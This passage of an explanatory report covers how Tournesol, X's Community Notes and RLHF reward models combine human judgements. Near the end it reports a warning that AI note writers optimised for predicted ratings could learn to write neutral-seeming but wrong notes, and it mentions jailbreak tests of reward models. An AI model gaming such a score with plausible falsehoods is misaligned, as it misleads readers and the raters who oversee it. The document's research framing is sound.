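where the user's own trust is the score they would have without their vouches. With β at 0.8, the multiplier is 4. The proof adds up a series. The user passes on at most 0.8 of their trust, the recipients pass on at most 0.8 of that, and so on, and 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4. However many fake accounts a fully trusted user sets up, those accounts can share at most four units of trust, in addition to the user's own one.

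The theorem limits what a person can do by vouching, but a dishonest administrator at a trusted institution could still create a hundred email addresses and use them to start a hundred accounts, each with a trust of 1.

Most newcomers would have no say if voting rights depended on trust alone. Tournesol's users asked for a more generous rule, so Solidago gives every rater of a video a minimum vote. This minimum is set as high as possible, up to one full vote, while keeping the total extra weight given to raters below 2 plus a tenth of their combined trust.

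For example, if ten fully trusted people have rated a video, they have ten votes, and newcomers without any trust share at most three. Three newcomers would get a full vote each, and three hundred would get a hundredth of a vote each, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more than three accounts.

### Scores from graded comparisons

Volunteers compare videos on a slider from −10 to 10. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't make full use of these answers because it models only which option won. In *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues extend it to comparisons that also record how strongly someone prefers one option.

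Let r be the slider's position divided by 10, with positive values favouring video x, and let d be x's score minus y's. In the version that Tournesol uses, the probability of each answer is proportional to exp(r × d). If the two scores are equal, every position is equally likely. As d grows, answers in favour of x become more likely. The average position is 3.1 when d is 1, 6.7 when d is 3, and 9 when d is 10. If r could only be 1 or −1, the formula would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the scores doubled.

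To fit a user's scores, Solidago minimises a total penalty. Each comparison between videos x and y contributes log(sinh(d)/d) − r × d, where d is x's score minus y's and r is the slider position, from −1 (fully towards y) to 1 (fully towards x). This term is smaller the better d fits the answer. Each score also adds 0.01 times its own square, which pulls it towards zero. If a user has made only one comparison and moved the slider halfway towards x, x scores about 0.9 and y about −0.9. If they moved it all the way, the scores are 5 and −5. In that second case, the comparison's penalty keeps falling as d grows, so the scores would grow without limit if there were no pull towards zero.

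Fageot and colleagues prove that, in this family of models, a single new comparison can change the scores only by a limited amount, which matters on a website where people often misclick. They also prove that the models are monotone, meaning that if a user changes their comparisons in a video's favour, the video's score in their personal model never falls.

Many preference models lack monotonicity, so a user who prefers one video to another can lower the preferred video's score. Suppose a model scores videos only by their length, and a user prefers a ten-minute video to a twenty-minute one. The model responds by giving length a lower weight. This raises the shorter video's score relative to the longer one's, but lowers both scores. Users who notice such effects have a reason to stop answering honestly. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six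 Llama language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and found that the score of a preferred answer sometimes fell during training.

Tournesol's original model avoids the problem by giving each video a separate score that doesn't depend on its features. But it gives every video the user hasn't compared a score of zero. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025), by members of the Tournesol team, extends the model to use information shared between videos. For example, the extended model can give each YouTube channel a score and add a separate correction for each video. A favourable comparison then also raises the scores of other videos on the same channel, and the model is still monotone. In simulations it was more accurate than the original, particularly when there were few comparisons.

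### Putting everyone on the same scale

Tournesol's volunteers choose which videos to compare. One may compare only excellent documentaries, and another mostly conspiracy videos. Each person's scores centre on zero, so the first volunteer's weakest documentary could score lower than the second's least bad conspiracy video.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how this can cause problems even when all voters agree. Two groups of voters hold the same opinion of four videos, shown in the first row, but each group has rated only three of the videos and uses its own scale.

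| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group's scores | −3 | −2 | 0 | not rated |
| Second group's scores | not rated | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First group, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | not rated |
| Second group, rescaled from 0 to 1 | not rated | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then taking the median for each video does not solve the problem. If the first group is larger, the medians are 0, 0.33, 1 and 1, so videos 3 and 4 tie even though every voter thinks video 4 is better. This happens because the first group never saw video 4.

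Allouah and colleagues prove that any method that normalises each voter's scores separately and then combines them in a reasonable way will sometimes fail to recover an opinion that all the voters share.

Their own algorithm, Mehestan, uses the videos that voters have in common. Both groups in the example rated videos 2 and 3. The first group's scores for them differ by 2 and the second group's by 4, so the second group is using units half as large. Mehestan halves the second group's scores to get 0, 2 and 3. These are still 2 points higher than the first group's on both shared videos, so it subtracts 2 to get −2, 0 and 1. The two groups now agree on both videos, and the combined scores of −3, −2, 0 and 1 have the same order and spacing as the shared opinion.

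With real voters, each pair gives a slightly different correction. Mehestan combines them using a method that limits any one voter's effect on the result, so no voter can distort the scale much by submitting strange scores.

Allouah and colleagues guarantee that Mehestan recovers a unanimous opinion if every pair of voters has two videos in common that both scored differently, and if enough people rate each video. The number they prove to be sufficient is

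(8 / L) × (largest gap between two videos / smallest gap)²,

where L is the most that one voter can change any result. In the example the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. If L is 0.1, the formula requires 1,280 raters for each video. Fewer may be enough in practice, but it is a demanding condition for a volunteer project.

Tournesol therefore uses a modified version. Among people with a trust of at least 0.1, it selects up to 100 who have compared the most videos. It puts their scores on a common scale, then adjusts everyone else's scores to fit that scale. This also saves computing time, which matters because the project runs on a modest server with four processor cores. The drawback is that a small group of enthusiasts sets the scale for thousands of people.

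Solidago then shifts the scores so that about 15% of them fall below zero, the value it gives to unrated videos. It does this because volunteers mostly rate videos they consider good, so a rated video with an average score is probably much better than a random one on YouTube.

### Combining the scores

After scaling, many scores are still extreme, some more than 30 standard deviations from the average. These would dominate a mean, and even a median doesn't limit their effect when a video has only one rater.

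Allouah and colleagues' solution is a regularised median, the value of z that minimises

z² / (2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the raters' scores. Each rater pulls the result towards their own score with the same force, however far away it is. The first term pulls the result back towards zero, with a force that grows as z does. Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so someone with a full vote can move the result by at most 0.1. The table shows what happens when one person gives a video a score of 50.

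| Scores | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 50 | 12.9 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.1 |

The extreme rater can't do much harm even when nobody else has rated the video. But three people who agree that a video deserves about 0.5 can't get it above 0.3, so good videos with few raters score lower than they should.

A rater whose score for a video is already above the result can't raise the result by pushing that score higher, just as the film club member couldn't make the hall warmer by asking for 40 degrees. This removes one reason to exaggerate, although raters' answers also affect how their scores are scaled. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether raters could gain by misreporting in some other way.

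Tournesol has replaced the median with a regularised 20% quantile. Regularisation pulls the result towards zero; without it, the nquantile is the score below which a fifth of the raters' scores fall, weighted by voting rights. Suppose six people give one video a 2 and four give it −2, while all ten give another video 0.5. The median ranks the first video higher, by 2 to 0.5, but the 20% quantile ranks the second higher, by 0.5 to −2. Hoang and colleagues chose the quantile to favour videos that almost everyone considers good over videos that half the community loves and half detests, an aim they share with Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X.

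The quantile also lets an organised group with slightly more than a fifth of the voting rights greatly lower a video's score once many people have rated it. The limit on each person's influence doesn't prevent this, because each member of the group uses only their own vote.

Solidago converts a combined score x into a displayed score of 100x/√(1 + x²), so a combined score of 1 is displayed as about 71. Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20, which corresponds to a combined score of about 0.204. Since each full vote moves a combined score by at most 0.1, a video needs at least three raters to reach the threshold.

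The same arithmetic shows how well the defences against fake accounts work together. If no trusted user has rated a video, untrusted accounts share at most two votes, however many there are. They can raise its score from 0 to 0.2, which displays as 19.6, just below the threshold. They could still push up a video that other people have rated fairly well. A fully trusted user who spread the maximum four units of trust among fake accounts would have at least five votes, enough in principle to raise an unrated video to about 45.

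### Evidence from simulations and from the platform

To test Mehestan, Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 voters and 300 options. The voters agreed about the options but used different scales, and each voter rated only some of the options. To make the problem harder, half the voters skipped the best fifth of the options and the other half skipped the worst fifth. Taking the median of the unscaled scores failed to recover the shared opinion. Rescaling each voter's scores separately before taking the median also fell short, even when voters rated many options. Mehestan succeeded once voters had rated enough options, but when ratings were very scarce it did worse than separate rescaling because too few voters had rated the same options.

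The average Tournesol user has compared very few of its videos. By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. This averages about 19 comparisons per user, covering at most 38 videos, or about 0.1% of the total. In Mehestan's test against malicious voters, honest voters rated about 8% of the options. The people who set Tournesol's scale are far more active than the average user, which should help, but the simulations don't show how well the method works for everyone else.

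Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago as a whole in 100 simulations, each with 30 users and 50 videos. Honest users had broadly similar tastes, while attackers reported the opposite of what honest users thought. With a tight limit on each person's influence, Solidago's scores correlated positively with the honest users' opinion even when attackers were the majority. A looser limit gave more accurate scores when most users were honest.

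In these simulations, everybody with a trusted email address was honest, so the first line of defence was perfect. The simulations also used the regularised median, so they didn't test the 20% quantile that Tournesol has adopted.

In a second set of simulations, users tended to rate videos they liked. This made the scores less accurate, especially when a tight limit on influence kept Mehestan from correcting people's scales. Better programming alone can't remove the trade-off between limiting influence and correcting scales, because a user with an unusual scale and an attacker may submit the same scores.

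Hoang and colleagues used data from the real platform mainly to choose settings. With L at 0.2, three contributors were enough to give a video a score above 40. The team feared that at 0.05 only videos with a very large number of raters would get a noteworthy score, and settled on 0.1. Several active users said that the new software interpreted their comparisons much better than the old, but the team did not survey users. It also did not measure whether people who follow Tournesol's recommendations learn more or are happier with what they watch, as the experiments on X and Facebook tried to do.

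### Whose judgements count

Tournesol has stayed small. It had over 7,000 contributors in August 2023 and over 10,000 active users a year later. The Firefox page for Tournesol's extension lists 1,968 users, and Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* listed over 4,000 on Chrome in February 2026. The project is still active, and it updated the Firefox extension in May 2026 with an appeal for "a very large panel of citizens" to take part.

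A few people can decide a video's rank. *Tournesol (English)*, a page where users share recommendations, lists a video that scored 33 after 51 comparisons by 12 contributors, which placed it in the top 3% of more than 11,000 videos. Another video scored 25 after 12 comparisons by seven people. In one week, the community evaluated only 15 new videos in English.

These contributors are volunteers, and people who choose to compare videos for a research project probably differ from YouTube's other viewers. Hoang and colleagues' account of the platform gives no breakdown of users by age, country or politics. Solidago protects the result against individuals who try to distort it, but it can't correct for a whole community that leans one way. If most volunteers like long science lectures, those lectures will score well, and the lack of disagreement among volunteers will look like a broader consensus.

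Trusted email domains may add to this bias. Tournesol's managers choose the domains by hand and publish the list, which Hoang and colleagues say future work should find a way to govern collectively. EPFL's domain is on the list, so a researcher there gets a trust of 1 by validating an email address. A shop assistant with a Gmail account would need vouches from eight fully trusted people, even if none of them had vouched for anybody else. The minimum vote makes this gap less important on videos with few newcomers among their raters, but the gap matters most when a subject attracts many newcomers.

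An open platform probably needs some such list. Checking everyone's identity would be fairer in principle, but it is difficult on a large scale and would put off people who want to stay anonymous. Vouching can only spread trust from people who are already trusted, and somebody has to choose those people first.

Users can also rate a video privately, but Solidago then halves their vote. Hoang and colleagues regard private ratings as a weakness because outsiders can't inspect them for signs of manipulation. They also recognise that some people need privacy, for example to support a video that criticises their government or employer. Halving private votes most affects videos that people have good reason to be afraid of praising openly. Under the current settings, four employees who privately recommend a video about their company have at most two votes between them, which is too few to reach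 the threshold without help, while three people who rate openly can reach it.

Each video's final score is the same for everyone. A shared score suits the question of which videos deserve a wider audience, and it means that Tournesol doesn't need to track what each viewer watches. However, volunteers may have different audiences in mind when they compare videos. An introduction to algebra might be one of the best videos on YouTube for a thirteen-year-old but useless to an engineer, and a single score can't reflect both judgements.

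Tournesol offers a partial remedy. Volunteers can also compare videos on separate quality criteria. According to an early white paper, *Tournesol* (2021), viewers can adjust how much each criterion counts in their own recommendations. A viewer who cares more about reliability than entertainment will see a different list, although the score for each criterion still comes from the same volunteers.

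## Community Notes: showing fact-checks that opposing sides find helpful

Tournesol gives a video a high score if few raters dislike it, whoever those raters are. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, also takes into account which raters usually disagree with each other. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers use the term "bridging" for ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval.

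Twitter launched the programme as Birdwatch in 2021, and at first a simple majority of raters decided whether each note was shown. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, date the switch to bridging to early March 2022. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and on X's own team, reports that Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems. Meta uses the same kind of algorithm as X and has stopped using outside fact-checkers for its American users.

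### How the model separates helpfulness from viewpoint

X's software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits a model that predicts every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the same for every rating and reflects how generous raters are overall.
- i_u is the extra generosity, or harshness, of rater u.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is how helpful raters find note n after the other terms have explained what they can.
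- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates every value from the ratings alone, without separate data on raters' beliefs. People who rate the same notes similarly end up close together on the line. On X, the line closely matches left–right politics.

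The computer fits all the values by regularised least squares, minimising the total of the squared errors, (actual rating − predicted rating)², plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint, all multiplied by the average number of ratings per note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty pulls a note's intercept towards zero as strongly as about nine imaginary ratings would. X shows a note if i_n reaches about 0.40, f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

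Suppose that raters belong to two camps, with f_u at 0.5 for everyone in camp A and at −0.5 for everyone in camp B, and that μ + i_u is 0.2 for all of them. With those values fixed, the model gives four invented notes these scores:

| "Helpful" in camp A | "Helpful" in camp B | Total "helpful" | i_n | f_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |
| 20 of 20 | No raters | 100% | 0.30 | 0.74 | No |
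| 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.93 | No |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.41 | 0 | Yes |

The second note has unanimous support, but only from camp A. To match those ratings, the prediction has to rise by 0.8 from the baseline of 0.2, and for camp A either a higher i_n or a higher f_n can produce that rise. Before scaling, the penalty would be 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096 using the intercept i_n alone, or 0.03 × 1.6² = 0.077 using viewpoint alone, with an f_n of 1.6. The penalty is lowest, at 0.043, when i_n contributes 0.36 and f_u·f_n contributes 0.44. As more people in camp A rated the note helpful, its i_n would approach 0.36, so even a million of them could not raise i_n to 0.40.

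When both camps approve of a note, the model has to account for it by raising i_n, because raising the viewpoint term f_n would increase the prediction for camp A but lower it for camp B by the same amount. This is why the fourth note passes with 16 supporters out of 20, while the third fails with 90 out of 100.

The separation is weaker when raters are close to the centre. If camp A's members were at 0.2 instead of 0.5, 20 of them could raise a note's score to 0.49 without support from camp B. For such cases, one of X's further checks requires at least four "helpful" ratings from people on each side of zero.

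### The same mathematics as film recommendation

This kind of model, called matrix factorisation, became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. In that competition, the positions of people and films represent tastes, such as a liking for action films. The product f_u·f_n is the most useful term there because it differs from person to person.

A recommender given the third note in the table would predict a rating of 0.97 from camp A and 0.03 from camp B. It would show the note to camp A and hide it from camp B, which would probably satisfy both. X instead uses the same fitted model to subtract the part of each rating explained by generosity and viewpoint, then decides from what remains whether to show the note to everyone or to no one.

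Bridging also differs from simply pooling everyone's ratings, which would rank the third note, with its 90% approval, above the fourth.

### Few notes appear, and many appear late

By the end of January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and cast 126.9 million ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes reached "helpful" status. Another 4.0% reached "not helpful" status, and the remaining 88.1% stayed at "needs more ratings". The proportions have changed little since. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), in an update to June 2026, reports a total of 2.75 million notes and finds that 9.4% of those written since 2024 were rated helpful.

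Some of the missing notes divided their raters, but many had too few raters. In the example with two camps, eight unanimous raters, four from each camp, would bring a note only to 0.38, and ten would bring it to 0.42. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X, also put the practical minimum at ten ratings. More than half of the notes awaiting a verdict have fewer than ten.

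Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that had passed every other check in the core model. A third of them would eventually reach 0.40 if further ratings resembled those they already had. But 69% of the older notes in this group received no more ratings from established contributors after the first three days.

The notes that do appear take an average of 26 hours to show up after the post is published. By then, most of the post's eventual audience has already seen it. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes typically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has occurred.

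Notes can substantially reduce the spread of posts, especially when they appear quickly. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% and roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted them. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that posts receive about 50% fewer reposts if a note arrives within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it takes about 48 hours.

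These percentages measure the drop in a post's engagement after a note appears, not the share of all misinformation that the programme prevents. If a note halves a post's later engagement but appears when 80% of the engagement is over, it prevents only 10% of the total. Most misleading posts also never receive a note. Unsurprisingly, a study of the programme's gradual rollout, which Laprevotte also cites, found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation overall.

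The evidence on quality and trust is more favourable. Medical professionals who checked 205 notes about Covid-19 judged 97% of them accurate. People trust notes more than plain labels that mark a post as misleading, largely because a note explains what is wrong. In Twitter's own survey, people who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post. But notes often rely on professional fact-checkers for their evidence, so they can't fully replace those fact-checkers.

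X could show notes sooner by lowering the threshold, but it would then rely on less evidence. Laprevotte proposes comparing each new note with notes that X has already published. The software would publish the new note if, on both sides, it had at least as much support as several of those earlier notes and no more opposition than they had. In a replay of about 857,000 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule published 75% of the notes X had shown, a median of 0.9 hours earlier, and almost 36,000 others. Raters whom X had sampled liked the additional notes about as much as the notes that only X's current rule published. But the replay could not show how contributors would behave under the new rule.

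Another way to reduce the harm from delays is to tell people about corrections they missed. In July 2026, Elon Musk said X would message users about posts that receive a note, according to *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (Campbell, 2026).

### Helpful notes that X never shows

There is no definitive record of which real notes are helpful, so it is hard to tell how many good ones the algorithm misses. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating notes and raters. They assigned each simulated note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, generated ratings from those values, and ran X's published code on the ratings. They counted a note as truly helpful if its assigned values met X's thresholds.

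When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The researchers then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings as sparse and unevenly spread as on X. The algorithm missed over 40% of the helpful notes in every condition, and over 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published fell short of the standard.

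The two tests differed in several ways, but comparing them suggests that scarce ratings cause much of the problem. The exact rates depend on the simulated population, so they are not estimates for X. They may even make the algorithm look better than it is, because the simulated raters followed the same formula that the algorithm uses to interpret ratings. That formula places viewpoints on a single line, and real people may disagree in more complicated ways.

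In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested this by refitting the model to 212.9 million real ratings and giving each rater and note two positions instead of one. The first again matched left–right politics. They interpret the second, which is largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second position improved predictions of ratings the researchers had held back, while a third helped little.

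X is much less likely to show notes that provoke the second kind of disagreement. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. For example, a note about a vaccine might persuade both left-wing and right-wing readers who trust health agencies but go unpublished because readers who distrust the agencies reject it.

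It is not clear that X should publish more of these notes. Some may be less helpful, and a system could reasonably also require agreement between people who trust institutions and people who don't. Selvam and colleagues also warn that a model with more dimensions might start bridging differences in writing style or sense of humour. The system's designers have to choose which disagreements a note must bridge, even if they can use data to find out how people disagree.

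Even with a perfect model of viewpoints, Community Notes would hold back accurate notes when one side rejects the facts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The rumour began with screenshots of the Associated Press website updating its totals. The news agency, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it, and both people and AI systems wrote notes about it, but none was published. DiResta supports Community Notes and thinks that requiring consensus makes the published notes seem more legitimate. On the most partisan subjects, however, this requirement often means that no correction appears.

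Small language communities face a simpler obstacle, which is a lack of raters. X published 7.8% of notes written in Greek, compared with about 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the rule's treatment of Greek notes did not cause the shortfall.

### How contributors respond to the system

Bridging depends on people rating notes honestly. If someone on the minority side marks notes as helpful because they expect the majority to do so, the model will infer agreement between the sides where little exists.

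X gave contributors a reason to do this in September 2022, when it began scoring them on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdicts. Newcomers had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. X wanted to favour people with good judgement, but the system measures judgement by agreement with its own results.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained on that side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts. The researchers conclude that contributors were conforming strategically to the expected consensus.

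Other explanations are possible. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon opened the programme to many more people, so the mix of notes and raters was changing at the same time. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that existing contributors shifted differently from newcomers, which suggests that new arrivals don't account for the whole change. Contributors might also have become less partisan because they learned to judge notes more fairly.

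Bertani and colleagues conclude that polarisation among contributors declined after the earlier switch from majority rule to bridging. Here too, ratings alone cannot show whether people changed their judgements or only what they report. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to conform by giving more weight to contributors whose ratings are consistent, given their usual viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted ratings outside its training data more accurately than X's algorithm did.

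Displaying a note also changes how contributors rate it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% of them later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. The number of ratings surged once a note was visible, with people who shared the note author's views becoming more supportive and people with opposing views becoming more negative. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were especially likely to disappear.

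Some of these reversals may have corrected mistakes, since a verdict based on 100 ratings is usually more reliable than one based on 15. But many of the people who rate a note after publication come because they saw a correction of someone they support or oppose, so they are not a random sample. X now holds a note back for a short time after it first qualifies, to collect more ratings, and freezes the note's status two weeks after it was written.

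### Coordinated groups

Bridging is harder to rig than an ordinary vote because a group needs its support to seem to come from people who disagree, rather than just many votes on one side. Selvam and colleagues used X's data to simulate a coordinated group attempting this. They estimated that the group could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes (those scoring below the median) over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. It could not do so with any note whose score was low enough for "not helpful" status.

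The study examined only the core model. X has other defences, including software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings. A bad note that becomes visible may also quickly attract honest raters who vote it down. So the 10.7% measures a weakness in the core model, not the success rate of attacks on X.

Groups can also try to keep helpful notes from appearing. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, bad-faith raters who made up 5–20% of all raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. This may be the more worrying threat, since the system already shows fewer than one note in ten.

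Contributors normally choose which notes to rate, but after the Stanford study, X also began asking some of them to rate particular notes. The software calculates a second score from the requested ratings alone and blocks a note if this score differs too much from the first. A group trying to manipulate a note's score cannot choose which accounts X asks, so it would need many more accounts to succeed. Tournesol limits fake accounts by relying on people to vouch for each other, whereas X's check works even if X cannot tell which accounts are fake.

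X publishes the code for Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings. This helps anyone who wants to manipulate the system, but it also made possible most of the research that has exposed the system's faults.

### AI writers and human raters

X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025. A few months earlier, academics and members of X's team had explained the reasoning in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). Language models can research a claim and draft a note within minutes, and the paper argues that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. AI systems may therefore write notes, but only people may rate them.

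R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analyses 423,915 notes from the programme's first seven months with AI writers, up to March 2026. AI systems wrote 7.4% of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Contributors cast about 304 ratings for each displayed AI note and 908 for each human one.

Those figures come from different sets of posts, so comparing them is unreliable. AI writers could work only on posts that users had already flagged, where a note may be more likely to succeed. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), two MIT researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. This time the human notes appeared more often: 18.0% of them did, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes.

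However, the raw result was unfair to the AI writer. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first in two-thirds of cases, and human notes collected almost twice as many ratings on average. Li and Bakker found that in individual ratings, the AI notes did better among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters, though their advantage was smallest among right-leaning raters. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many notes of each kind would have appeared was too small to be statistically reliable.

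AI writers tend to write notes on posts that don't need them. In R Street's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes gave as the reason that no note was needed, compared with 42% for human notes. In one case, an AI system correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. R Street estimates that contributors spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes they considered unnecessary.

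Since then, AI systems have become the main source of the notes people see. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, according to Miller and colleagues. R Street had warned that a few unidentified operators might dominate the programme, and X itself turned out to be the largest operator. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts run by the company wrote 55% of helpful notes in September, and argues that X has taken back much of the power it had given its users.

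Miller and colleagues, whose paper came out about two weeks before DiResta's article, emphasise that contributors still control which notes appear. They also emphasise that the AI writer uses contributors' time well, since its notes attracted only 22% of all ratings. It does this partly by predicting contributors' preferences. X trained one language model on past Community Notes data to write notes that people would find helpful, and another to reject drafts that they probably wouldn't. In June the system drafted notes for posts about 240,000 times, and submitted notes in only about a sixth of those cases. A third model checks the early ratings of each submitted note every minute, and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to succeed.

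This filtering is hard to avoid when there are too few raters for the notes already waiting, but it also means that predictions of what contributors will like increasingly determine which notes they can choose from. If the models underestimate support for an unusual note, contributors may never see it and show that the prediction was wrong. Human writers provide some protection, and in June 30% of the posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. But Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that new note writers have become less likely to write a second note.

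Li and colleagues propose training AI note writers on the predicted ratings of different kinds of people, combined into an expected value of i_n. They warn that a system trained to maximise this score could become skilled at writing notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Agreement between opposing sides protects well against partisan errors, because one side usually has a reason to object, but much less well against errors that both sides find plausible. Raters may also have little time to catch such errors, as R Street assumes that a contributor spends only a minute and a half on each rating, including reading the post and checking the note's sources.

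## Chat assistants trained on pooled ratings or adapted to each user

Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also collect judgements from people who disagree, and they usually train one assistant on all of them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer pools these comparisons and fits a reward model, a preference model that gives any answer a score.
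3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step includes a penalty for moving the assistant too far from its starting model. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in theory, this step multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(t × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The developer chooses t, which sets how strongly the scores change the assistant. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in theory gives the same result.

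### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its real one. If the model predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores also have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers by their real win rates. This is also their Borda order, because an answer's win rate is its Borda count divided by its number of comparisons. In the film club's five rankings, B, A and C have Borda totals of 7, 6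 and 2 from 10 comparisons each, so their win rates are 70%, 60% and 20%.

Developers can change this rule without noticing. Many ask several raters about each pair of answers, keep only the majority's choice, and discard the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the film club example, this data cleaning would move A above B.

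Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. This protects users from answers that many would strongly dislike, but Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Some disagreements don't fit any set of scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. A Bradley–Terry model predicts a win rate of two-thirds only if the two scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would then add up to about 2.08, but they must add up to zero because the cycle starts and ends at the same answer. A crude reward model that represents all three answers identically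 avoids this problem by giving them the same score, but it ignores real differences between them. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a model with an intermediate level of detail often had the best overall fit.

Clones, which can change a Borda result, are common here because language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can delete exact copies, but deciding whether two similar answers count as the same is harder. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a proof that weighting comparisons differently can make the scores robust to near-copies, by one formal definition. Dong and colleagues cite a similar result by Hollender and Kraiczy, whose weights ensure that the fitted scores respect unanimous preferences.

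Pooling can also combine ratings made on different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others had chosen the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for one trained on both.

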